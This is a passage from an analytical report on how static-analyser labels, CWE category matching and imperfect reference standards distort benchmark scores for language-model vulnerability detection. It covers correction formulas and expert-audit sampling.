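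Codex judged whether each alert was true or false after reading the tool's report and inspecting the project's code. Codex was also one of the tools being compared, which is awkward because it had to judge its own alerts. People checked 621 of its verdicts across the C, C++ and Java projects and agreed with 94%. For each tool in each project, they checked up to five alerts that Codex had judged true and up to five it had judged false. Codex never raised more than six alerts in a C or C++ project, so people probably checked nearly all of its verdicts on its own alerts there.

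Li, Zhang and colleagues, in *Towards More Accurate Static Analysis for Taint-Style Bug Detection in Linux Kernel*, examined alerts from Suture, a research tool that traces untrusted input to dangerous operations. Suture raised 251 alerts on device drivers in an Android version of the Linux kernel, of which 24 were real bugs, a precision of 0.10. A CodeQL query that the team wrote for a similar purpose raised 24 alerts on the drivers, of which one was real.

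The verdicts came from manual inspection and depended on the definition of a bug. The Suture paper had reported that 51% of the tool's alerts were false, but it calculated that figure after filtering the alerts further, and it counted every integer overflow as a bug, even a harmless one.

Human reviewers also make mistakes. Li and colleagues built BugLens, a filter that uses a language model to check whether an attacker could do damage with the flagged operation and whether the code already prevents it. BugLens kept all 24 real bugs and cut the false alarms from 227 to 9, which raised precision to 0.72. Four of the 24 were alerts that Suture's reviewers had dismissed as false. In one, the code appeared to limit an untrusted value, but some paths through the program bypassed the limit. The team found these four by examining the alerts that BugLens kept, so the alerts that both BugLens and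 the reviewers rejected may include other real bugs.

False alerts were also common in a study of commercial software. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 433 alerts about advertising software from the Chinese technology company Tencent, which had built the analyser for its own use. The alerts warned of null dereferences, out-of-bounds array accesses and divisions by zero, and 328 of them (76%) were false.

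At Tencent, a developer reads each alert alongside the code and records a reason if it is false. A second reviewer checks the decision, and a senior colleague decides any case the first two cannot settle. Each alert takes 10 to 20 minutes on average. Du and colleagues left out alerts on abandoned code and alerts without enough surrounding code to judge, so the 76% rate may not hold for everything the tool reported. Still, developers who knew the software made these decisions as part of their normal work, so their verdicts are more credible than those of outsiders seeing the code for the first time.

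### Real weaknesses that nobody can exploit

Defenders of analysers can object that many of these "false" alerts correctly describe real weaknesses that are impossible to exploit. Li and colleagues give an example from the Linux kernel, which keeps time in a counter called `jiffies`. A driver may add a user-chosen timeout to this counter, and the sum can overflow. An alert about a possible overflow here is correct, but the overflow is harmless because the kernel compares times in a way that still works after the number wraps around. Li and colleagues report that 61.2% of the flagged bugs in their evaluation were harmless.

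The objection has some force when an evaluation is meant to measure whether models recognise weaknesses. An overflow that no attacker can reach today may become dangerous when someone adds a new caller, so a model deserves some credit for noticing it. But many false alarms describe no weakness at all. In the GPAC example, the pointer is never null. Tencent's reviewers asked only whether each bug was real, not whether an attacker could use it, and they still rejected three-quarters of the alerts.

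Hermann and colleagues' survey of 246 analysers cannot settle this dispute. It recorded what the papers reported and did not test any of the findings. Only 11.8% of the papers, about 29, claimed that their analyser had found at least one exploitable vulnerability. In 18.3%, about 45 papers, developers had confirmed a finding or it had received a CVE. Only one paper used exploitability as a measure of success, so some of the others may have found exploitable flaws without trying to prove it. The percentages also count papers rather than alerts, so a paper that claimed one exploitable vulnerability among thousands of alerts is included in the 11.8%.

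The survey shows that an analyser's creators have rarely demonstrated that attackers can exploit the code it flags. Hermann and colleagues explain that this is difficult to demonstrate for a buffer overflow because an attacker must be able to get harmful input to the faulty line, and a standard overflow check does not examine whether they can.

Even an accurate alert can make an evaluation's result wrong. In libiec61850, a communications library for power systems, all three Infer releases reported two places where the program stores a value and never uses it. Both reports may well be correct, but neither describes a security problem. Because of them, Infer got credit for detecting CVE-2020-15158, which developers fixed by adding a check on packet size in another file. If a language model had reported the missing check, its report would not have matched any entry in a reference made from Infer's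 alerts.

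## How weakness categories are assigned and matched

Infer got credit for CVE-2020-15158 because the scoring rule did not take into account what its alerts reported. An evaluator can avoid such errors by also requiring an alert to report the right type of weakness, which usually means comparing CWE numbers. But several CWEs can describe the same flaw, so the evaluator has to decide how closely related two of them must be to count as a match.

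### Levels of the CWE hierarchy

The catalogue contained 956 weaknesses when version 5.0 came out in October 2026, according to MITRE's *News & Events* (2026). MITRE, the American non-profit that maintains it, sorts them into four levels of detail.

| Level | What it describes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pillar | A broad theme | CWE-664, improper control of a resource through its lifetime |
| Class | A weakness in abstract terms, usually for any language or technology | CWE-119, operations outside the bounds of a memory buffer |
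| Base | A weakness with enough detail to suggest how to detect or prevent it | CWE-787, out-of-bounds write |
| Variant | A weakness tied to a particular kind of product, language or technology | CWE-415, double free |

MITRE arranges the catalogue into several "views" for different users. MITRE's *CVE → CWE "Root Cause Mapping" Guidance* describes a full hierarchy that starts from ten pillars, and a simplified view with about 130 weaknesses that are common in the National Vulnerability Database. In the full hierarchy, each weakness below the pillars has at least one parent that is more abstract.

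A weakness can have different parents in different views. In the full hierarchy, double free comes under CWE-825 (expired pointer dereference). In the simplified view, MITRE puts it directly under CWE-672, a broader class that covers using any resource after its release. An evaluator who gives credit for a shared parent therefore needs to specify the view.

### Who assigns the CWE

The developers of some analysers, such as Flawfinder, assign CWE numbers to alerts. Many other tools use their own names for defects, so researchers who want to compare them must map those names to CWEs. Lipp and colleagues did this for their six analysers. For Infer and CodeChecker, they read the documentation for each type of alert and asked the developers about any that were unclear. Russell and colleagues also assigned CWEs themselves when they cut VDISC's 390 types of alert to 149.

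Mapping analyser alerts to CWE categories requires judgement. For example, VDISC labels Clang's out-of-bounds array alerts as CWE-805 (incorrect length value). If the access is a write, a model that answers CWE-787 (out-of-bounds write) has described the flaw at least as well, but an evaluation that requires the same number would mark it wrong.

For a publicly recorded vulnerability, the CWE comes from the organisation that issues the CVE, often the software's vendor, or from analysts who process the record later. MITRE tells them to identify the mistake that led to the vulnerability and to choose a base or variant weakness, using a class only if nothing more specific fits. MITRE acknowledges that the industry does not do this "accurately at scale". CVE descriptions often describe mainly what an attacker can achieve, such as running malicious code, and may not mention the mistake.

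Two of the labels in VDISC, CWE-119 and CWE-20, are classes that MITRE discourages people from assigning to real vulnerabilities. MITRE's *CWE-119*, last updated in September 2025, explains that people often choose this label for vague reports when a more specific one, such as out-of-bounds read or write, would fit. MITRE's *CWE-20*, updated in April 2026, raises the same objection to "improper input validation". It adds that people misuse this label when a program transformed its input incorrectly rather than failing to check it.

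The labels CWE-119 and CWE-20 are both still common in vulnerability records. In July 2026, GCVE's *CWE-119*, a page in a public vulnerability database, listed 18,175 entries labelled CWE-119. *CWE-20*, a page from Luxembourg's computer incident response centre (CIRCL), listed 16,709 entries labelled CWE-20.

With such broad labels, exact matching can penalise a model for being precise. If the reference label is CWE-119 and the model outputs CWE-787, it gets no credit, even though its answer fits MITRE's advice and gives more information than the reference.

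### From an analyser's rule to a pillar

Lipp and colleagues compared weaknesses at the top of the CWE hierarchy to avoid penalising tools for small differences in category. They mapped Cppcheck's `deallocuse`, CodeQL's `cpp/use-after-free` and Infer's `USE_AFTER_FREE` to CWE-416 (use after free). The parent of CWE-416 is CWE-825, which also covers double free, and CWE-825 falls under the top-level category, or pillar, CWE-664. A tool that reports a double free therefore has the right category for a use after free.

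That seems fair for these two errors, since both involve memory the program has already released. But CWE-664 also covers out-of-bounds writes, memory leaks and incorrect conversions between numeric types, so a tool that reports any of these also gets the category right for a use after free.

Stopping lower in the hierarchy is not straightforward either, because a weakness can have more than one parent. MITRE lists CWE-825 under both CWE-119 and CWE-672. A use after free is therefore related to an out-of-bounds write through CWE-119, and to other uses of a released resource, such as writing to a closed file, through CWE-672.

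### One overflow under four matching rules

CVE-2017-5130, a vulnerability in Libxml2, shows how much the matching rule can matter. The function `xmlMemStrdupLoc` copies a string by calculating how much memory the copy needs, allocating that memory and writing the string into it. If the calculation causes an integer overflow, the buffer is too small and the copy runs past its end.

| Line | What the code does | Alerts |
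|---|---|---|
| 3 | Calculates the size of the string | None |
| 6 | Requests memory for the string and a header | CodeQL and the commercial analyser: CWE-401, memory leak |
| 18 | Copies the string with `strcpy` | CodeQL and Flawfinder: CWE-120, copy without checking the input's size; commercial analyser: CWE-676, potentially dangerous function |
| 19 | Returns the copy | CodeQL: CWE-401 |

Suppose an evaluator uses these alerts as the reference and accepts a match with any of them. A model that finds the true cause would answer CWE-190 (integer overflow). The next table compares the grades for that answer and two others under four rules.

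| Model's answer | Same CWE | Same parent | Same pillar | Same function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CWE-190, integer overflow | No | No | No | Yes |
| CWE-787, out-of-bounds write | No | Depends on the view | Yes | Yes |
| CWE-401, memory leak | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first answer fails every rule that considers the category, because GCVE's *CWE 190* lists integer overflow under the pillar CWE-682, incorrect calculation, and none of the tools' alerts belong to that pillar. But MITRE's guidance calls for this answer, because it names the original mistake and MITRE's *CWE-190* lists it in version 5.0 as a base weakness that people may assign to real vulnerabilities.

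The overflow causes the out-of-bounds write, whose parent category is CWE-119. CWE-119 is also the parent of CWE-120 in the simplified view, but not in the full hierarchy.

The memory leak CodeQL reported passes every test, but it is probably not a real defect, because the function returns a pointer to the memory it allocated and the caller can free it later. A model that repeated CodeQL's mistake would therefore score higher than one that correctly identified the vulnerability.

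Taking the category from the benchmark's record of the CVE might not solve the problem. Lipp and colleagues write that the tools' alerts have the correct class for this vulnerability, but also use the function as an example of CWE-682. Both can be right only if the benchmark recorded the vulnerability by its consequence, an out-of-bounds write under CWE-664. The integer overflow would then still fail at pillar level, and the leak would still pass.

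### How much category matching raises the miss rate

Lipp and colleagues scored every tool with and without the category requirement. The table shows the share of the 192 vulnerabilities that the commercial analyser (the best single tool) and the best combination of tools missed under each rule.

| | Any alert counts | Alert must have the right pillar |
|---|---|---|
| Best tool, at least one affected function flagged | 47% | 70% |
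| Best tool, every affected function flagged | 64% | 80% |
| Best combination, at least one affected function flagged | 30% | 57% |
| Best combination, every affected function flagged | 43% | 69% |

Under the more lenient location rule, the commercial analyser's detections fell from about 102 to about 58 when the weakness pillar also had to match. In the other 44 or so cases, it had flagged an affected function but reported a weakness from the wrong pillar. Exact matching would probably lower the count further, since a shared pillar is the loosest category rule the hierarchy allows.

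Some of the 44 were presumably due to chance, since the tool flagged so many functions. Others may resemble the Libxml2 case, where the alert describes the consequence and the record gives the cause. The two kinds should be treated in opposite ways, but the study does not report how many of each there were.

The results for incorrect calculations suggest that cause and consequence do get mixed up. When any alert counted, the six tools together found 78% of the 27 vulnerabilities in this pillar, a higher share than in any other. When the category also had to be right, they did better on resource errors (CWE-664) and missing checks for exceptional conditions (CWE-703) than on incorrect calculations. Lipp and colleagues suspect that the tools do not distinguish well enough between types of weakness. Another possible reason is that analysers usually flag the place where the damage may occur,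 so they report a wrong calculation as a memory error.

Requiring weakness categories to match can also change how tools rank. Under the lenient location rule, requiring the same pillar was enough to move Flawfinder past CodeQL into second place. The two had similar detection rates, so the change was small.

### CWE-Trace: measuring the distance between categories

A grade of right or wrong doesn't show how far a model's answer was from the correct one. *Calibration Without Comprehension* (Zibaeirad and Vieira, 2026) measured this distance with a benchmark called CWE-Trace, which covers 74 CWEs. Its 834 samples come from 417 Linux kernel vulnerabilities, with one sample from before each fix and one from after. Two reviewers removed changes unrelated to security and kept the functions, macros and type definitions needed to understand each flaw. The vulnerabilities in 628 samples date from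 2024 or earlier. The other 206 samples come from 2025, to reduce the chance that models saw them in training.

The distance between a predicted weakness $p$ and the correct one $g$ is the number of steps up the hierarchy from $p$ to their nearest common ancestor $a$, plus the steps down to $g$:

$$d(p,g) = \text{up}(p,a) + \text{down}(a,g)$$

If the flaw is a use after free and the model answers "double free", the nearest common ancestor is their parent, CWE-825. The path goes up one step and down one, so the distance is 2. Answering CWE-825 gives a distance of 1. Zibaeirad and Vieira also record the direction of the error, calling an answer "shallow" if it is an ancestor of the correct weakness, "deep" if it is a descendant, and "lateral" if it is on another branch under a common ancestor.

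The paper tested seven open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, all without further training. On average, 4.2% of the answers for the 2025 vulnerabilities were exactly right and 86.5% were lateral errors. GPT-4.1-mini did best, with the correct CWE as its first choice for 14.7% of the vulnerabilities, although the abstract gives the best figure as below 1.3%.

Zibaeirad and Vieira interpret the lateral errors as answers with the right level of detail on the wrong sibling branch, but many of the errors must have been much further away than a sibling. Siblings are two steps apart, whereas the average distance was 4.95 for Llama 3.1 and 6.22 for Qwen3-Coder.

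The models seemed to do better when they only had to identify the pillar, but 60.2% of the 2025 vulnerabilities belong to one pillar, CWE-664. A model that always answered CWE-664 would score almost as well as StarCoder2, which was right for 61.0%. When accuracy is averaged across the five pillars in the 2025 set, the best model scored 23.8%, while always answering CWE-664 would give 20%.

### Wrong categories in widely used datasets

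Zibaeirad and Vieira also compared their reviewers' labels with those in three datasets built from security fixes: PrimeVul, MegaVul and LineVul. They found 281 overlapping samples, which they call contaminated because a model trained on these datasets might already have seen the vulnerability. The dataset's category differed from the reviewers' in 88 of these samples (31%). The paper's table lists only 84 of the 88 as incorrect and does not account for four MegaVul samples. Labels matched the reviewers' most often in LineVul (78%) and least often in MegaVul (67%).

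These figures cover only Linux vulnerabilities, so they may not hold for the rest of the datasets. A disagreement also doesn't prove that the dataset is wrong. Zibaeirad and Vieira explain that a common error was to label the symptom instead of the cause, but their own labels sometimes do the same. The benchmark labels CVE-2024-41010 as CWE-416 (use after free), but the use after free happened because a developer stored a value as true or false when the program needed a counter.

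Labels also go out of date as MITRE revises the catalogue. About 12% of the older vulnerabilities in CWE-Trace had a CWE that MITRE now prohibits assigning to real vulnerabilities, and Zibaeirad and Vieira grouped them under "other". An evaluation that keeps such labels can penalise a model for using the current catalogue.

### What models learned from VDISC's categories

The same study tested whether training on analyser labels helps models name weaknesses. Zibaeirad and Vieira fine-tuned three open models, with 4, 8 and 32 billion parameters, on each of five datasets, including VDISC. These models are far weaker than the best models of late 2026, so their scores don't show what current systems can do.

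On the older vulnerabilities that belong to VDISC's five categories, training on VDISC raised exact accuracy by 33.3 percentage points for two of the models and by 26.7 for the third. There were only 15 such samples, so these gains amount to five more correct answers for each of the first two models and four for the third. On all other categories, accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly.

After training on VDISC, the models also gave fewer answers that were wrong but related to the correct weakness. They were more often either exactly right or far off, which suggests that they had learned to use five labels without learning how weaknesses relate to one another.

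Training on VDISC also did not help the models distinguish vulnerable code from fixed code. Before training, Llama 3.1 flagged 31% of the older vulnerable samples and cleared 68% of the fixed ones. Afterwards, it flagged 90% of the vulnerable samples but cleared only 7% of the fixed ones. A model's category accuracy can therefore rise even if it flags nearly everything as vulnerable.

### Whether a near miss should count

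Supporters of lenient matching argue that partial understanding is useful. Someone who receives a report of a double free and finds a use after free has still learned that the program mishandles released memory. Lipp and colleagues argue that exact matching would undervalue tools that output a closely related and equally correct CWE. Their rule gives full credit for any weakness under the same pillar, including more specific children of the recorded category, so a model that outputs CWE-787 where the record has CWE-119 would pass. Zibaeirad and Vieira likewise argue that an answer in the right family can narrow an investigation.

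The argument for strict matching is that an evaluation should not reward luck. If an alert only has to be in the right function, flagging a harmless `strcpy` in a vulnerable function can earn a point. Matching by pillar excludes some of these cases, but 117 of the 192 vulnerabilities in the benchmark of Lipp and colleagues belong to one pillar, CWE-664. A tool that assigned CWE-664 to every alert would have the right category for 61% of the vulnerabilities.

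Being strict about one part of a match can't make up for being lenient about another. Snyk's benchmark ignored location, so a model could get credit for the wrong instance of a common flaw. Ceka and colleagues required both the location and the CWE to match. This rules out more lucky matches, but it also rejects answers that name the cause of a flaw where the reference names the consequence.

Crediting children of the reference category is easier to defend than crediting everything under a pillar, because a child is a more specific version of the same weakness, while two weaknesses under one pillar may have little in common. Crediting children would fix the problem with CWE-119, but not the Libxml2 case, because an integer overflow is not a type of out-of-bounds write.

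MITRE's catalogue also links weaknesses to others that they can cause. It lists twelve that can lead to CWE-119, including integer overflow and incorrect calculation of a buffer's size. An evaluator could accept either the cause or the resulting weakness, and so give the Libxml2 model credit for naming the overflow while still rejecting the leak. However, the twelve also include CWE-20, "improper input validation", so a model that gave that answer for every buffer overflow would get full credit unless the evaluator excluded the labels that MITRE discourages.

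A list of acceptable answers for each vulnerability would be more reliable than a general rule, but experts would have to prepare it. The CWE-CVE Benchmark project planned to publish such a dataset in early 2026, using mappings that MITRE's experts made for their annual list of the 25 most dangerous weaknesses. The dataset was meant to give both the root cause and other applicable CWEs for each vulnerability. With such a list, an evaluator could accept both the integer overflow and the out-of-bounds write in Libxml2 without accepting every other memory error.

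## How the reference's errors change a model's score, and whether they can be corrected

A list of acceptable weaknesses for each vulnerability would improve the matching, but the analyser would still miss vulnerabilities and raise false alarms. In a real evaluation, nobody can measure exactly how much these errors distort a score, because nobody knows which functions are truly vulnerable. An invented example with a complete set of right answers shows how the distortion arises.

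Suppose a test set has 10,000 functions, of which 200 are vulnerable. The analyser flags 50% of the vulnerable functions and 10% of the safe ones. A language model is more accurate on both groups, flagging 80% of the vulnerable functions and 5% of the safe ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so that within each group, knowing the analyser's verdict on a function doesn't help predict the model's.

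| | Vulnerable | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both flag the function | 80 | 49 | 129 |
| Only the analyser flags it | 20 | 931 | 951 |
| Only the model flags it | 80 | 441 | 521 |
| Neither flags it | 20 | 8,379 | 8,399 |

The analyser labels 1,080 functions vulnerable, but only 100 of them are. The model flags 650 functions, including 129 of those 1,080, so its recall against the analyser's labels is 11.9%. Its true recall is 80%, because it found 160 of the 200 real vulnerabilities. Its precision against the labels is 19.8% (129 of 650), compared with a true 24.6% (160 of 650). Using the analyser's labels lowers F1 from 0.38 to 0.15.

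A copy of the analyser would score 100% on every measure. Its true recall would be 50% and its true precision 9.3%.

### Misses and false alarms distort different scores

Write $p$ for prevalence, $r$ and $f$ for the analyser's recall and false-positive rate, and $s$ and $q$ for the model's. If the errors are independent, then

$$\text{apparent recall} = \frac{prs + (1-p)fq}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

$$\text{apparent false-positive rate} = \frac{p(1-r)s + (1-p)(1-f)q}{p(1-r) + (1-p)(1-f)}$$

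$$\text{apparent precision} = \frac{prs + (1-p)fq}{ps + (1-p)q}$$

Apparent recall is the fraction of analyser-flagged functions that the model also flags. It is a weighted average of $s$ and $q$, in which the weight on $s$ is the analyser's precision. In the example that precision is 9.26%, so apparent recall is $0.0926 \times 0.80 + 0.9074 \times 0.05 = 0.119$. More than 90% of the weight falls on $q$, the rate at which the model flags safe code. A model with no misses and no false alarms would have an apparent recall of only 9.3%, lower than the flawed model's 11.9%.

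Suppose the analyser still missed half of the vulnerabilities but raised no false alarms. The model's apparent recall would equal its true recall of 80%, because under independence the vulnerabilities that the analyser catches are no easier or harder for the model than the others. Its apparent precision would fall to 12.3%, because the 80 vulnerabilities that only the model found would still count as false positives.

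Suppose instead that the analyser caught every vulnerability but kept its false alarms. The model's apparent false-positive rate would be correct at 5%, but its apparent recall would be 17.7%. *Estimating the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests* (Hui and Walter, 1980) cites the same pattern in medicine. Ignoring an older test's false positives makes a new test seem to miss more cases than it does, and ignoring the older test's misses makes the new one seem to raise more false alarms.

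Apparent recall, unlike true recall, depends on prevalence. If half of the 10,000 functions were vulnerable and both tools kept the same error rates, the model's apparent recall would rise from 11.9% to 67.5%. The US medical regulator's guidance for test makers, *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (FDA, 2007), has a milder example. A new test matches 90.9% of an older test's positives when 23% of patients have the condition, but 76.8% when 7% do, although neither test has changed. Two evaluations that use the same analyser can therefore report very different recall for the same model.

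The reference's errors also shrink the differences between models' scores. If two models have the same false-positive rate and their true recalls are 80% and 60%, the 20-point gap becomes 1.9 points in the example. The better model still scores higher, but chance could easily reverse such a small gap.

### When the model and the analyser make the same mistakes

Independent errors are unlikely in practice. *Detecting departures from the conditional independence assumption in diagnostic latent class models* gives two reasons from medicine. Tests often work in a similar way, for example by measuring the same substance in the blood, and severe cases may be easier for all of them to detect. Both reasons also apply to code. An analyser and a model may both flag a harmless `strcpy`, and both may catch an obvious overflow but miss a subtle one.

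To allow for this, let $c_v$ be the amount by which the share of vulnerable functions that both tools flag exceeds $rs$, and let $c_s$ be the amount by which the share of safe functions that both flag exceeds $fq$:

$$\text{apparent recall} = \frac{p(rs + c_v) + (1-p)(fq + c_s)}{pr + (1-p)f}$$

Safe functions outnumber vulnerable ones 49 to 1 in the example, so shared false alarms usually affect the score far more than shared discoveries. The model raises 490 false alarms, and under independence the analyser also flags 49 of those functions. If the analyser instead flags 245 of them and nothing else changes, the model matches 325 of the analyser's labels. Its apparent recall rises to 30.1% and its apparent precision to 50%, twice the true figure, although it finds the same vulnerabilities and raises as many false alarms as before.

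Depending only on how much the two sets of flags overlap, this model's apparent recall could be anything from 5.6% to 54.6%.

Shared errors can also make a weaker model score higher than a better one. A weaker model might find only half of the vulnerabilities and raise 490 false alarms, half of them on functions that the analyser flags. If it finds vulnerabilities independently of the analyser, it matches 295 of the analyser's labels, an apparent recall of 27.3%. The better model from the original example, whose errors are independent of the analyser's, gets 11.9%.

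This limits the argument Sun and colleagues used for their CodeQL comparisons, that relative trends remain reliable even when an analyser's labels are wrong. In simulations of medical tests, *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies* found that an imperfect reference could have a fairly small effect on the difference between two tests. The effect was large only when the errors of one test, but not the other, correlated strongly with the reference's errors. Comparing two similar models is therefore safer than comparing a model trained on analyser labels with one trained on something else.

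### Reporting agreement instead of accuracy

One compromise is to keep the analyser but stop treating its output as the right answer. The FDA recommends this when a new medical test can only be compared with an imperfect older one. The calculations stay the same, but recall becomes "positive percent agreement", the share of the older test's positives that the new test also marks positive. "Negative percent agreement" is the same measure for negatives. In the example, these are 11.9% and 94.2%.

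The FDA also asks for the full table of counts and advises against reporting overall agreement alone. In the example, the model and the analyser agree on 85.3% of the functions, but a model that never flagged anything would agree with the analyser on 89.2%.

Some security research already reports results this way. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (2026) compares vulnerability scanners with OSV, a database of known vulnerabilities. The paper calls findings absent from OSV "ground-truth-relative false positives", because some may be real vulnerabilities that the database had not yet included. It calls the share of a scanner's findings that appear in OSV "overlap" instead of precision.

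Agreement is useful for some purposes, such as deciding whether a model could replace an analyser that a company already trusts, but it does not measure how many vulnerabilities the model finds. A model may agree poorly with the analyser because it is bad or because it is better than the analyser, and the FDA warns that no statistical method can determine which from the agreement figures alone.

### Correcting a score with known error rates

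If the analyser's error rates are available from another study, an evaluator can try to work backwards to the model's true scores. The approach comes from epidemiology. Rogan and Gladen (1978), in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, showed that the share of people who test positive is a poor estimate of how many have a disease, and explained how to adjust it. If $t$ is the share that the test flags, then

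$$p = \frac{t - f}{r - f}$$

The analyser in the example flags 10.8% of functions. Subtracting its false-positive rate of 10% and dividing by $0.5 - 0.1$ gives the true prevalence, 2%.

The same idea works for the model's scores. Let $a$ be the share of all functions that both tools flag and $b$ the share that only the model flags. Under independence,

$$a = prs + (1-p)fq$$

$$b = p(1-r)s + (1-p)(1-f)q$$

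These are two linear equations in the unknowns $s$ and $q$, and their solution is

$$s = \frac{(1-f)a - fb}{p(r-f)}, \qquad q = \frac{rb - (1-r)a}{(1-p)(r-f)}$$

With $a = 0.0129$ and $b = 0.0521$, they return exactly the right answers, a recall of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%.

Correcting for the reference's errors can change a score greatly. Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues (2021), in *Comparative diagnostic accuracy studies with an imperfect reference standard*, reanalysed a study that compared a cell test for precancerous changes with biopsies. The test appeared to find 65% of cases before they corrected for errors in the biopsies, and 89% afterwards. In their simulations, the correction was accurate whether the reference was better or worse than the new test, as long as the two tests' errors were independent and the condition was neither very rare nor very common.

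The correction is much less dependable when vulnerable functions are rare. Suppose an evaluator in the example assumes that the analyser's recall is 0.7 instead of 0.5. If the prevalence and number of alerts are unchanged, the analyser's implied false-positive rate is 9.6% and the model's estimated recall is 55%. If the evaluator assumes that the analyser's recall is 0.4, the model's estimated recall is 105%, which is impossible.

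A small error in $f$ can distort the score even more. If the evaluator knows $r$ but takes $f$ to be 10.5% instead of 10%, the estimated prevalence falls to 0.8% and the model's estimated recall is 203%. On a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and safe functions, the same error would change the estimated recall only from 80% to 81%. Umemneku Chikere and colleagues warn of impossible results when prevalence is below 10%, and found them in data on tooth decay, where the corrected recalls of two devices were 104% and 109%.

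Even if the evaluator knew $p$, $r$ and $f$ exactly, chance would still give the corrected recall in the example a standard error of about 12 percentage points, despite the 10,000 functions. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* (Edwards, Zivich and colleagues) shows the same problem with rapid HIV tests, where the correction lowered the estimated prevalence from 5.3% to 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 points.

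If $r = f$, the formulas divide by zero. The analyser then flags vulnerable and safe code equally often, so its labels contain no information about which functions are vulnerable. In most of the configurations that Tang and colleagues tested, $r$ was close to $f$.

Shared errors invalidate the correction even when all the rates are right. In the version of the example with 245 shared false alarms, the formula gives a recall of 325%. An evaluator can see that this is impossible, but weaker dependence between the errors can produce a wrong answer that looks plausible.

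The necessary rates are also hard to find. In Hermann and colleagues' survey of 246 analysers, only 39 papers reported recall and 43 reported precision. Measuring either requires a labelled benchmark. Edwards and colleagues note that rates taken from one study must also hold in the study that uses them. An analyser's recall on short synthetic programs would not hold in an evaluation on Linux drivers.

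Researchers increasingly use the Rogan-Gladen correction when one language model judges another's answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) estimates the judge's error rates from a set of answers with known labels, provides a confidence interval for the corrected score, and suggests how to divide the labelling effort to narrow that interval. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the interval can be very wide when the judge barely separates right answers from wrong ones. Reusing one set of error rates for several models also requires that the judge's error rates be the same for every model's answers. An analyser labels the code before any model is tested, so its $r$ and $f$ are the same for every model, but its errors may be independent of one model's errors and not of another's.

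An evaluator who is unsure of the reference's error rates can report a range of scores. *The Role of AI-Based Software BrainScan*, an evaluation of software that looks for strokes in brain scans, made 50,000 random draws of plausible error rates for the human experts who supplied the reference. It discarded draws that implied negative numbers of patients and reported how many draws remained. For the invented analyser, values of $r$ from 0.5 to 0.7 would put the model's recall between 80% and 55%, which is a wide range but far more informative than 11.9%.

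### Auditing a sample from every cell

Borrowed error rates become unnecessary if experts check some of the functions themselves. Hawkins, Garrett and Stephenson (1999), in *Some Issues in Resolution using an Imperfect Gold Standard*, worked out how to do this with a sample from each of the four combinations of verdicts. Let $n_i$ be the number of functions in cell $i$ and $v_i$ the share of the checked functions there that are vulnerable. Each cell then contains an estimated $n_i v_i$ vulnerabilities, and

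$$\text{recall} = \frac{n_{\text{both}}v_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{model}}v_{\text{model}}}{n_{\text{both}}v_{\text{both}} + n_{\text{model}}v_{\text{model}} + n_{\text{analyser}}v_{\text{analyser}} + n_{\text{neither}}v_{\text{neither}}}$$

The method uses the analyser's verdicts only to sort the functions, so the analyser's mistakes make the audit less efficient but do not bias the result. The method does not assume that errors are independent.

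Hawkins and colleagues use 3,000 invented medical samples to show how sorting reduces the number of checks needed. A new test appears to detect 90% of cases. Checking 200 samples from each of the four cells gives an estimate of 95.6%, with a margin of about 1.4 percentage points. Without the sorting, the same precision would take about 1,450 checks instead of 800. However, roughly two-thirds of the samples in this example are positive.

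Vulnerable functions are much rarer, so most of the work goes into the functions that neither tool flags. In the example, this cell holds 8,399 functions and 20 vulnerabilities, or one for every 420 functions, so an audit of 400 would find about one. Suppose experts have checked every function in the other three cells and found 180 vulnerabilities, 160 of which the model also found. Each vulnerability in the sample of 400 then represents 21 in the cell. The estimated recall is 89% if the sample contains no vulnerabilities, 80% if it contains one, 72% if it contains two and 66% if it contains three. A random sample would contain none about 38% of the time.

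Halving this uncertainty would take about 1,400 checks instead of 400. The other three cells contain 1,601 functions. Tencent's reviewers needed 10 to 20 minutes per alert, and at that rate, checking those functions and 400 silent ones would take 330 to 670 hours. An evaluator can reduce the work by sampling the larger cells, or by grouping the silent functions by the model's confidence and checking more of the suspicious ones, as long as the calculation weights each group by its size.

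Precision takes much less work to measure because experts can ignore the 9,350 functions that the model didn't flag and review only the 650 that it did. A random sample of 200 flagged functions would estimate the true precision of 24.6% to within about five percentage points.

Comparing two detectors' recall is also easier than measuring either one's. Both recalls have the same denominator, the total number of vulnerabilities, so it cancels when one is divided by the other. If an audit of everything either tool flagged shows that the model found 160 vulnerabilities and the analyser found 100, the model's recall is 1.6 times the analyser's, however many vulnerabilities both missed. For an evaluation that only needs to compare tools, this is the best argument for keeping the analyser and auditing its output.

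The experts must also be reliable. *Total Recall, Language Processing, and Software Engineering* (2018) cites a miss rate of up to 47% for people inspecting code. If reviewers missed 47% of the vulnerabilities in every cell of the example, the estimated precision would fall to 13%, but the estimated recall would still be 80% because its numerator and denominator would shrink by the same proportion. Reviewers may also look less carefully at code that no tool has flagged. If they caught every vulnerability in the flagged cells but missed 47% of those in the other cells, a complete audit would put the model's recall at 84%. Hiding the tools' verdicts from the reviewers makes this less likely.

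### Auditing only the disagreements

One way to reduce the checking is to have experts review only the functions on which the model and the analyser disagree, which medical researchers call discrepant resolution. In the example, experts would check 1,472 functions, and every shared verdict would count as correct without review.

The experts would find 80 vulnerabilities among the functions that only the model flagged, and 20 among those that only the analyser flagged. The evaluation would also count all 129 functions that both tools flagged as vulnerable, although 49 of them are safe, and overlook the 20 vulnerabilities that both missed. The model's recall would come out as

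$$\frac{129 + 80}{129 + 80 + 20} = 91.3\%$$

and its precision as $209/650 = 32.2\%$. Both are too high, because an audit of disagreements can correct errors that hurt the model but never errors that help it. The FDA points out that even a coin flip in place of the expert would improve the apparent agreement. In the example, coin flips would on average raise the model's apparent recall from 11.9% to 45% and its apparent precision from 19.8% to 60%.

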